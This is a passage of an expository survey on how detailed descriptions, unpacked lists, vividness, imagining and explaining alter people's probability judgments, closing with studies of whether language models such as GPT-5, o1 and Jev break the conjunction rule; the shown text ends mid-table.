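The exercise had the most effect on the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are comfortable with exceptions. It had less effect on hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory. This was surprising, because foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research. A fox can see how almost any scenario might happen, including those a hedgehog can dismiss because they don't fit the theory. The foxes gave too much probability to too many scenarios, which made their forecasts less accurate.

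Tetlock found a similar effect when experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They estimated how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at various points in the crisis. When they considered the violent endings in detail, they judged them more likely, and the two sets of estimates no longer added up to 100%.

The experts' estimates can total more than 100%, even though support theory makes two alternatives add up to 100%, because the experts weren't comparing the same two descriptions each time. Suppose "a peaceful ending" has a support of 70 and "a violent ending" has 30, so the estimate for peace is 70%. If listing the violent endings raises their support to 50, the estimate for violence is 50 ÷ 120, or 42%, and the two estimates total 112%.

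When the estimates for competing futures add up to more than 100%, a forecaster can correct the total by dividing each estimate by it. If the total is 150%, an estimate of 60% becomes 40%. But this shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so if detailed scenarios raised one estimate more than the others, it keeps that relative advantage.

### Lists that lower the estimate

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples of an event made no difference to people's probability estimates, but listing untypical ones lowered them. For example, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". This effect, called superadditivity, is the reverse of subadditivity and contradicts support theory, which says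 that unpacking an event into examples never lowers its support.

An earlier experiment shows that the effect depends on how typical the listed examples are. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 British and American students short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Tarantulas are a typical example of a pet that such a girl might hate, while horses are not.

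The researchers also tested whether it was enough to have an example in mind. Some students spent a minute memorising a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses", and then answered the question that named no animal. The averages over seven such questions were:

| | Typical example | Untypical example |
|---|---|---|
| Example named in the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| Example memorised beforehand | 55.1% | 55.0% |
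| No example | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Only naming an atypical example in the question clearly changed the estimate, lowering it by almost 12 percentage points. Recalling horses had no effect by itself, so the students must have changed what they were judging. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people normally judge a category by its typical members. "Some types of pets" already makes them think of spiders and snakes, so mentioning tarantulas adds nothing. Mentioning horses makes them judge partly by an animal that Sarah almost certainly likes.

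Listing examples could lower the estimate if people average the support for them instead of adding it up. If "tarantulas" has a support of 8 and "horses" has 2, the sum is 10, but the average is 5. Averaging can make people judge "A or B" less likely than A alone. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite an experiment in which "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although every journalist fits the second description. The effect did not appear when the question was about a randomly chosen American. They suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they think about how often things happen.

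The students might have thought that "horses or some other types of pets" meant only animals like horses. To prevent this, the questions included the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets". That makes the misreading less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some students may not have noticed that the alternative shows which pets count.

Some questions with only two answers also pose a problem for the formula. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others how likely the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 100%, although the formula requires exactly 100%. Hardly anyone knows either freezing point, so each statement may have seemed poorly supported to the people judging it.

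### When to expect an increase or a decrease

Whether a list raises or lowers an estimate depends on what people would have thought of without it. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, explain that two properties of the examples matter: how typical they are, and how much support they have compared with the examples they replace. Together with the earlier experiments, this gives the following predictions:

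| What the question does | Expected effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Lists typical examples that people would think of anyway | Little or none |
| Lists likely possibilities that people would overlook | Higher |
| Lists untypical examples with weak support | Lower |
| Lists the alternatives to the event | Lower |
| Asks about each part separately and adds up the answers | Higher total |

Mentioning an overlooked possibility can raise an estimate. Rottenstreich and Tversky asked some people how likely it was that a criminal trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and asked others how likely it was to end in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group gave a higher median estimate, probably because few people think of a hung jury unprompted. The list was complete, so there was no vague "some other outcome" for people to neglect.

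In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that, overall, people gave higher estimates when the listed examples were diverse than when they were similar. One question asked how likely it was that an Italian businessman would travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Another replaced Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki, which pilot studies had matched to them for typicality and support. One explanation is that three cities in eastern Europe keep people's attention there, while Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki bring the whole continent to mind. In the first experiment, the average estimate for questions without examples fell between those for similar and diverse lists, so naming cities could make the same event seem more or less likely, depending on which cities they were.

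### How this differs from the conjunction fallacy

Lists and added conditions can look alike. "A flood caused by an earthquake, a hurricane or anything else" describes the same event as "a flood", so the two should have equal probabilities. "A flood caused by an earthquake" excludes floods with other causes, so it cannot be more probable than "a flood". Readers can easily miss the words "or anything else", which make the list cover every flood.

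Someone who judges the earthquake flood more probable than a flood from any cause has made an error in a known direction. But when someone gives the same event two different probabilities because it was described in two ways, at least one must be wrong, and we can't tell which from the rules of probability alone. The list may have corrected an oversight, or it may have drawn too much attention to the examples. Only evidence about the event itself, such as the share of American deaths from natural causes, can settle the question.

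Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of weighing one named disease against "something else". They also suggest listing the specific alternatives to the diagnosis a doctor already favours, which should reduce overconfidence. In the case of the actress, a doctor who suspected gastroenteritis would have to name appendicitis before estimating how likely gastroenteritis was.

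## Whether vividness and imagination make claims more believable

Describing a patient doubled up in pain makes appendicitis easier to picture but, unlike naming the disease, doesn't add a possibility to consider. Experiments have found only weak evidence that vivid descriptions persuade, though many people who design advertisements and health campaigns believe they do. Experiments more consistently show that people judge an event more likely after imagining it or explaining how it could happen.

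### Vivid messages

In a typical experiment on vividness, two groups get the same argument, but one group's version has photographs, concrete words or a personal story and the other's is plainer. Taylor and Thompson reviewed this research in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote this conclusion at the start of their own review, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. Some experiments found the reverse effect. In Frey and Eagly's experiment, people who heard a recorded editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the vivid material distracted them from the argument.

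People may still believe that vividness persuades because vivid messages seem persuasive. In two experiments from 1988, Collins, Taylor and colleagues found that people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, although it changed their attitudes no more than the plain one did.

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments, most of them with students. They measured each effect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ:

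| | Effect on attitudes (d) | Effect on intentions (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without small experiments | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means a random person who saw the vivid message has a 59% chance of being more favourable than a random person who saw the plain one. With a d of 0.17 the chance is 55%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

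Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to exclude 30 of 57 eligible articles because the full text or the necessary data were unavailable, and they also had to leave out non-significant results reported without averages. Their plots of the results were lopsided, as they would be if small experiments that found nothing had gone unpublished. They considered this bias unlikely because a statistical test for it was not significant, but the p-values (0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions) are too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to be reassuring.

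The effect on attitudes was larger when people remembered more of the message, when they had more positive thoughts about it, and when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, rather than a health risk. This pattern fits the earlier proposal by Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, that vividness makes people think more about a message, which makes it more persuasive if their thoughts are favourable and less persuasive if they are not. But the memory result comes from only eight experiments, and the result on positive thoughts from only six.

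Personal testimonials had a larger effect on intentions than other kinds of vividness did. But a testimonial is also evidence, since it reports what happened to somebody.

Blondé and Girandola's figures are for attitudes and intentions, not for how probable people thought a claim was. A photograph of a beach can make someone keener to book a holiday there without changing how likely they think it is to rain. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that vivid wording makes a claim seem more probable.

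### Trivial details in testimony

In a mock trial, changing a few words had a much larger effect. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment that he and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. College students read about a trial in which one eyewitness said the defendant was the culprit and another said he was not. The defence witness described what the culprit had dropped as "a few store items" in one version and as "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi" in another.

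This detail made no significant difference on its own. But when the prosecution witness also said that she couldn't remember the items, 6% of students who read the detailed testimony voted to convict, compared with 47% of those who read the vague version.

The students seem to have used the sweets as evidence about memory, because they judged that the detailed witness remembered the culprit's face better. This resembles the argument that a detailed report can be a sign of a reliable source. The inference is sensible, but it may be wrong about eyewitnesses. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit had worse memories for peripheral details, perhaps because studying a face leaves less attention for the surroundings.

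The effect of trivial details is also unreliable. In four later studies by Bell and Jones, trivial details had no significant effect on how honest people thought someone was.

### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment conducted before the 1976 American presidential election, in which 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. The students already knew that either man could win, so imagining the result probably didn't reveal a possibility they had overlooked.

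Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding to events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another of their experiments, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television, and others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. This result is impressive because it measured what people did, but imagining cable television may have just made them want it more.

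These studies used events that are easy to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, first published in 1985) tested what happens when imagining is difficult. Students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy, while others read about symptoms that are harder to imagine, including an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Imagining the disease with familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, while trying to imagine the other version made them think they were less likely to.

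Concrete detail can lower a probability judgment when the detail is hard to imagine. An inflamed liver is as specific as a headache, but a student who struggles to imagine it may take the difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. Schwarz and colleagues found something similar with memories in 1991. People who recalled six occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled twelve, apparently because the difficulty of finding twelve affected the ratings more than the number of examples did.

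### The simulation heuristic

*The simulation heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) gives a general account of these effects. People sometimes judge how likely an event is by recalling similar ones, as when someone estimates the divorce rate by thinking of divorced friends. When an event has no close precedents, they have to construct a scenario instead. The simulation heuristic is the habit of judging an outcome's probability by how easily one can construct a scenario that leads to it.

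Kahneman and Tversky mostly studied how people imagine alternatives to the past. In one of their problems, two travellers share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, but the other was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Almost everyone thought the traveller who missed the delayed flight would be more upset. Both had expected to miss their flights, but it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

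In forecasting, the heuristic makes events that can happen in one easily imagined way seem more likely than events that can happen in many obscure ways. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of collapsing after a fraud scandal and a 1% chance of collapsing from each of 20 duller causes, such as a lost supplier or a badly timed loan. Only one of these collapses can happen, so the duller causes add up to a 20% chance, four times that of the scandal. Someone who judges each possibility by its most easily imagined scenario will still worry mostly about fraud, because none of the duller causes makes as good a story.

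More recent work connects the heuristic to memory. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2023) propose that people judge an unfamiliar risk by simulating it from whatever experiences come to mind. In their 2020 survey, Americans overestimated how deadly Covid was, and those who overestimated the share of Americans with red hair were more pessimistic about the virus. Bordalo and colleagues think this is because some people find it easier to imagine rare things. But random error could produce the same pattern, because it raises estimates of small quantities. People who make more errors would then overestimate both the share of redheads and the deadliness of Covid, regardless of what they had imagined.

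### Explaining how an event could happen

Explaining a hypothetical event can also make it seem more likely. Ross, Lepper and colleagues first demonstrated this in 1977, according to *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995). People read a psychiatric patient's case history and wrote an explanation of why the patient might later have committed suicide, or why the patient might have contributed to the Peace Corps. Explaining the event made them think it was more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

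Later experiments found the same effect with elections, sports results and theories about society. In one experiment, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining why it might be true. People who explained why they might succeed at a puzzle expected to do better, and some studies found that such explanations also changed later behaviour. A higher expectation may therefore be partly justified for events that depend on the person's own effort.

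The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident in it because they temporarily assume it is true, then look for evidence that fits and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. A student who explains a Carter victory might note that voters were tired of Washington and find this explanation convincing. Because the student doesn't also try to explain a Ford victory, they don't find out whether they could explain it equally well.

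On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it, even if they never work out what would cause it. Carroll's results fit this view. In both experiments, students who imagined and explained the event made predictions no different from those of students who only imagined it.

Causes may still matter, since people in the conjunction experiments made more errors when the added detail explained the event. But those people read a claim that contained a cause, whereas Carroll's students had to think of one themselves. Students who imagined Carter's victory may have thought of reasons for it without being asked, in which case the explanation task would add little.

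The standard remedy for this bias is to explain the opposite outcome too. Hirt and Markman showed in three experiments that the second outcome doesn't have to be the opposite. For example, someone who has explained why a pupil with special needs would do better work after moving to an ordinary classroom could then explain why the work would get worse or stay the same. Either explanation should reduce the bias, as long as the alternative seems plausible.

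Hirt and Markman also examined why this works. Their results favoured the explanation that a second plausible outcome makes people realise the future is less predictable than they had thought, so they consider further outcomes. The results gave less support to the possibilities that people split the difference between the two outcomes they had explained, or were so confused that they chose the middle of the scale. This works best when people weigh the outcomes against one another, since the experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises imagined many futures and gave too much probability to all of them.

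### Details that look rigorous

Some details make a claim look scientific without adding a picture or story. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant statements about the brain. As Skeptic's *The Rise of Decorative Neuroscience* recounts, laypeople thought the explanations with neuroscience were better. The effect was strongest for bad explanations, such as ones that only restated the finding.

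This result had two possible causes besides neuroscience. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* pointed out that any scientific-sounding material might have had the same effect, and the added sentences also made the explanations longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated length from neuroscience in a study of 322 people and found that each independently made explanations more satisfying. In a second study, 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

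Replications have found less support for the effect of brain images than for the effect of neuroscience text. A well-known 2008 experiment by McCabe and Castel found that a brain image made an article more credible. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated it in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Irrelevant neuroscience in text does have a small effect on average, but more on how satisfying an explanation is than on how convincing it is. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) retested the original finding about neuroscience explanations with students and people online, and it did not fully hold up, according to a summary by Psych Safety.

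Mathematics can impress people in the same way. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of them. The equation made no sense there, but people tended to rate that abstract more highly. The effect did not appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, who may have found it easier to see that the equation was meaningless. The experiment used only two abstracts and one equation, so it cannot show how general the effect is.

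Precise numbers can also suggest knowledge. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people take a precise figure as a sign of the speaker's confidence. This is often a fair inference in conversation, because someone who says a bridge is 217 metres long has probably looked it up, while someone who says 200 may be guessing. The inference fails when a speaker can be precise without knowing more, as when a forecaster multiplies three rough guesses of 70% and reports 34.3%.

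### Longer reasons and better forecasts

Forecasting tournaments let researchers compare how good an argument seems with whether it led to an accurate forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for political and economic events and could write down their reasons. In the final season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of these explanations from 1 to 5 without seeing the accompanying probabilities.

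Karvetski and colleagues compared those ratings with length and with a score based on a language model. The model, GPT-4o, checked each explanation for 60 features, such as use of past frequencies or extreme confidence. A formula fitted to earlier seasons then turned the results into a single score. For 5,190 explanations, the correlations were:

| | With readers' ratings | With the forecast's accuracy |
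|---|---|---|
| Length (square root of word count) | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| Score based on the language model | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Readers' ratings | – | 0.07 |

Taking the square root of the word count gives extra words less weight in a long text, so that going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225. Readers gave longer explanations much higher ratings, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and it was also unrelated in the full set of 55,463 explanations.

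Luck keeps all the correlations with accuracy low, because an event with a well-judged 10% probability still happens one time in ten. But luck affected the model-based score too, and that score still correlated better with accuracy than length or the readers' ratings did.

Part of the link between length and ratings comes from the instructions, which told readers to reward explanations that used a checklist of good forecasting practices, including comparisons with similar cases and attention to unlikely events. Covering more of the list takes more words. However, when Karvetski and colleagues accounted for 50 of the explanations' features, length still had more weight in the ratings than any of them. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, but readers hardly penalised it.

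Across whole seasons, people who wrote longer explanations were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because they put more effort into their forecasts. A reader choosing between two forecasters might therefore give a little weight to how much each usually writes, but the length of an explanation is not a reason to prefer one forecast over another.

Readers did better in a second dataset, with questions about the summer of 2025. They rated how helpful 42,809 explanations were for revising their own forecasts, and their ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the model-based score's 0.16. People's impressions of an argument can therefore be more informative than they were in the first tournament, possibly depending on what they are asked to look for.

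### Which effects have solid support

The strength of the evidence depends on what people were judging. Researchers who studied imagination and explanation usually asked people how likely an event was, whereas those who studied vividness and length mostly asked whether they liked a proposal or an argument.

| Feature | Effect on judged probability | Effect on other judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining or explaining an event | Well supported, and weaker after explaining a plausible alternative | Can change behaviour |
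| A cause within the claim | Supported by the conjunction experiments | Makes events seem more plausible |
| Ease of imagining | Supported, but by fewer direct tests | Also affects how people rate themselves |
| Vivid wording or pictures | Little direct evidence | Small average effect on attitudes and intentions |
| Length | Little direct evidence | Raises ratings of an explanation's quality |

A lively scenario could still raise a reader's estimate if it leads the reader to imagine the event. The same scenario in plain language might have the same effect, so removing colourful adjectives from a forecast is unlikely to be enough. Much better evidence supports asking the reader to explain how things could turn out differently.

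## Whether language models commit the conjunction fallacy

Language models learn to predict the next word in text, much of it written by people who find detailed stories convincing. The models might therefore pick up the conjunction fallacy too. But the same text includes many explanations of the Linda problem, so a model can answer that problem correctly without applying the conjunction rule to other problems.

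Imannezhad and colleagues cite several early studies, including one by Binz and Schulz in 2023, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often committed the conjunction fallacy and sometimes did worse than people. GPT-4 made fewer errors.

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero under probability theory. The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's, though larger models' sums deviated less. But a model that answered 50% to every question would produce a similar pattern, so the result is weak evidence that added detail misleads models.

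A wrong answer to a conjunction question can have at least three causes, and each leaves different signs:

| Cause | Signs |
|---|---|
| The model recalls the answer to a known puzzle | It solves the original but fails when the wording or logic changes |
| Its answers vary at random | Errors come and go when the question is repeated or reworded |
| Detail pulls its judgment upwards | Errors persist, and are more common when the added detail fits the story |

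### Recognising the Linda problem

The name "Linda" alone can affect a model's answers. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, gave models 500 new conjunction problems, each preceded by a worked example, either the Linda problem or the same problem about someone called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 of the problems only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the figures were 253 and 18. GPT-4o showed no such difference when it answered directly (14 and 18), but it did when told to think step by step (64 and 22).

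Recalling the Linda problem can also produce a wrong answer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to Linda's description stating that she is active in the feminist movement. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The second is certain because the description states it.

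OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, chose "bank teller", explaining that a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. Neither option was a conjunction. o1 had described the "classic form" of the problem and answered that instead. It rejected the statement that fitted Linda best, so detail had not misled it.

The altered Linda problem was one of 97 well-known puzzles that Malek and colleagues made trivially easy with small edits. The model o1 solved 87% of the original puzzles but only 60% of the easy versions. Its successor, o3, solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the easy versions. For 64 of the easy puzzles, the researchers also wrote versions with the same logic but a different story. Every model they tested did better on these than on the easy versions that resembled the originals, so the resemblance was causing errors.

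A similar gap appeared in Jev, a model made by TypeSafe that reads a text and a question, then returns a choice and probabilities instead of writing an answer. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the original conjunction problem 500 times, and it was right every time. They also gave it an edited version 500 times, in which the choice was still between a person having a certain occupation and the same person having that occupation and belonging to an activist group. Jev was wrong every time, and gave the wrong answer an average probability of about 97%.

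Random variation can't explain 500 identical errors. Jev may have learned the answer to the original problem without learning the rule, although Imperatrice and colleagues note that their result does not prove this.

### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

In the most detailed comparison between a language model and people, Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, questions that Americans had answered before the 2020 election. The questions were about Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning particular states, and had no famous answer.

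Each session simulated one of 553 people from the human study. The prompt stated that person's age, gender, education and home state, such as a 54-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio. It repeated the original instructions to give a first impression as a whole number from 0 to 100, and to answer as if the result were still unknown. With 78 questions in each session, the study collected 43,134 judgments:

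| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments that broke the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judgments that were lower than one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average miss when two probabilities should total 100% | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average miss when four probabilities should total 100% | 125 points | 0.1 points |

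GPT-5 judged two results together about 13,000 times and rated the pair above both of its parts only about a dozen times.

The individual errors were mostly small, and some may have been little more than rounding. On average, GPT-5 gave Biden about a 9% chance of winning Missouri and a 70% chance of winning Michigan. If Biden had won Missouri, he would almost certainly have won Michigan too, so the probability that he won both should be only slightly below 9%. A model that answers 9% for Missouri and 10% for both states breaks the conjunction rule by one percentage point.

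Simulated people who made more errors with "and" also made more with "or", with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among real people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that one mechanism produces both errors, and that GPT-5 behaves like the early quantum model, which rules out double errors. They add that the correlation may instead reflect how few errors GPT-5 made.

Arithmetic may also explain why errors with "and" come with matching errors with "or". Suppose a model's probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 100%, even when the event is a combination of results. If the model rates "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri" two points above "Trump wins Ohio", it must also rate "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" two points below "Biden wins Ohio". The same holds for every error with "and", whatever its cause.

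The design limits what the comparison shows:

- **Personas.** Age, gender and education had no clear effect on GPT-5's error rates. The 553 sessions are therefore closer to one participant answering 553 times than to 553 different people.
- **First impressions.** The prompt asked for intuitive answers, but the researchers left the model's reasoning setting at its default, medium. GPT-5 could therefore reason before answering. Totals within a tenth of a point of 100% look more like calculation than intuition.
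- **Restricted memory.** GPT-5 could see only the instructions and its last seven questions and answers. This was meant to imitate human memory, but the researchers did not test other limits. Seeing recent answers may have helped the model keep related answers consistent, and losing earlier ones may have caused some of its errors.
- **Election questions.** "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" adds a second result but no motive, cause or lively description. A model could do well here and still be misled by a story about an earthquake that causes a flood.

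GPT-5's training data may also have included the result of the 2020 election. To check whether this explained the model's low error rate, the researchers repeated the test with 100 simulated people, the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. The share of "and" judgments that broke the rule fell further, to 12.9%.

Other recent models have also done well on direct tests of the conjunction rule. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Across nine other languages, Haiku's rate ranged from 5% to 15%. But all the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 comparisons for each model and language, so a rate of 5% may be a single error.

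### Claims made of several parts

A model's estimates can satisfy the conjunction rule even when its estimate for a combined claim is too high. If a model assigns 50% to a sub-claim, and 60% to the rest of the claim given that the sub-claim is true, it should assign 30% to the whole claim. An estimate of 45% would satisfy the rule because it is below 50%, but it would be too high given the model's other two estimates.

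Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models for this kind of error. The test uses the law of total probability, in which X is a claim and Z is a second fact that affects it:

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not-Z) × P(X given not-Z)

The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so they couldn't adjust one answer to match another. Potash then compared each model's direct estimate of X with the estimate that its other answers implied.

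Some of the claims had two to five parts, with invented names so that models could not answer from memory. One claim stated that a publisher had its headquarters in a certain building, that it published a certain author, and that the author wrote about subjects such as the Cold War. Models read reports on each part from sources of varying reliability. If Z is the statement that the publisher published the author, the whole claim can't be true without Z, so the second half of the formula is zero. The correct probability was 49% for Z and 94% for the whole claim if Z was true, which gives 46% for the whole claim.

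Over all types of question, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to agreeing with themselves. Their direct estimates differed from the implied ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Three other models showed larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, and on claims with several parts they leaned in different directions. Potash measured the leans in log-odds, the logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P). The last column below applies each average lean to a claim whose parts imply a probability of 46%:

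| Model | How the question described the sources | Average lean | Direct estimate if the parts imply 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | In numbers | +0.22 | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | In words | +0.19 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | In words | −0.32 | 38% |

In the publisher example, an estimate of 51% for the whole claim would break the conjunction rule, because the sub-claim about the author has a probability of only 49%. An overestimate of this size is enough to break the rule here because the rest of the claim is almost certain once that sub-claim is true. In most claims, the estimate for the whole would still be lower than the probability of each part.

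Haiku and DeepSeek lean towards overrating combined claims, but Gemini leans towards underrating them, so overrating is not a general tendency of language models. The evidence for each lean is also thin, because the averages come from a few dozen comparisons, some of which split the question by whether a source was reliable instead of by a sub-claim.

When an estimate for the whole is higher than the estimates for the parts allow, the estimates for the parts may be too low. Potash could check this because every question had a correct answer. When the direct estimate for the whole was far from the one implied by the parts, the implied estimate was closer to the truth 28% of the time for Haiku, 38% for DeepSeek and 64% for Gemini. These figures cover all types of question, but they suggest that Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct estimates were often more accurate.

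Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random inconsistency from errors that persist across wordings. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap between direct and implied estimates. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging its answers across wordings would reduce them, but more of Gemini's gaps persisted. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most questions and reliably wrong on a few.

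Even the persistent errors mostly differed from one question to the next. A consistent bias in one direction explained little of them, which is evidence that a general preference for detail was not their main cause. A model was about equally consistent whether the wording of a question led it to reason for longer or shorter.

### Unpacking and subadditivity

Researchers can also test models for the two effects that support theory predicts in people, unpacking and subadditivity.

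Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for both effects in Jev and in Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. For example, one sentence could imply another, contradict it or do neither. The models judged whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was "Y or Z", which is the same as "not X". For Qwen, the researchers used the probability that the first word of its answer would be "yes". The averages over all labels were:

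| Statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 33% | 38% | 24% |
| "The label is not X" | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| "The label is Y or Z" | 67% | 62% | 43% |
| Total for the three single labels | 100% | 114% | 71% |

Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Both gave the list "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", whereas support theory predicts a higher one. But this was a weak test. Every question had already defined all three labels, so the list could not introduce an easily overlooked possibility the way "a hung jury" did in the question about trials.

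Jev's estimates were subadditive, totalling more than 100% for 159 of the 160 texts. Jev may have focused on each label and neglected the others, but noise could also raise the totals. In Costello and Watts's noise model, a noise rate of 0.14 moves estimates towards 50%, raising an average of 33% to 38% and lowering one of 67% to 62%. Jev's averages were 38% for "X" and 62% for "Y or Z". Noise does not explain why the average for "not X" stayed at 67%, so the wording must also have affected the estimates.

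Qwen's total of 71% reverses the human pattern, but the total depends on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers, its average for a single label was 34%, which implies a total of about 103%. Li and colleagues did not use this method for the "Y or Z" questions, so it's unclear whether Qwen's written estimates would show an unpacking effect.

The study also tested a rule closely related to the conjunction rule. "The label is Y" can't be more probable than "the label is Y or Z" or "the label is not X", because it is more specific than either. Jev rated the specific label more than five percentage points higher in 8% of these comparisons, and Qwen did so in 15%. Jev's answers to a repeated question differed by only about one point on average, so random variation is unlikely to explain all of its errors. These questions contained no story, so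 a model can rank a specific claim too high even without vivid or fitting details.

### Whether a fitting detail misleads models

The most direct way to test whether models favour more detailed claims is to change only the added detail and keep the evidence and the shorter claim the same. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024. In one of their examples, Kai is a community leader who cares about preserving his Pacific Islander heritage. A model has to choose between "Kai is a law enforcement worker" and the same statement with a detail that either fits his description (he takes part in cultural preservation organisations) or is unrelated to it (he learns to play the ukulele). The shorter statement is the right choice in both versions.

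They compared fitting and unrelated details in 400 pairs of problems. Most added a reason or purpose to an event in a short story or news report, and the rest added a symptom to a patient's case. The models answered without any worked examples:

| Model | Right only with the unrelated detail | Right only with the fitting detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 360 | 5 |
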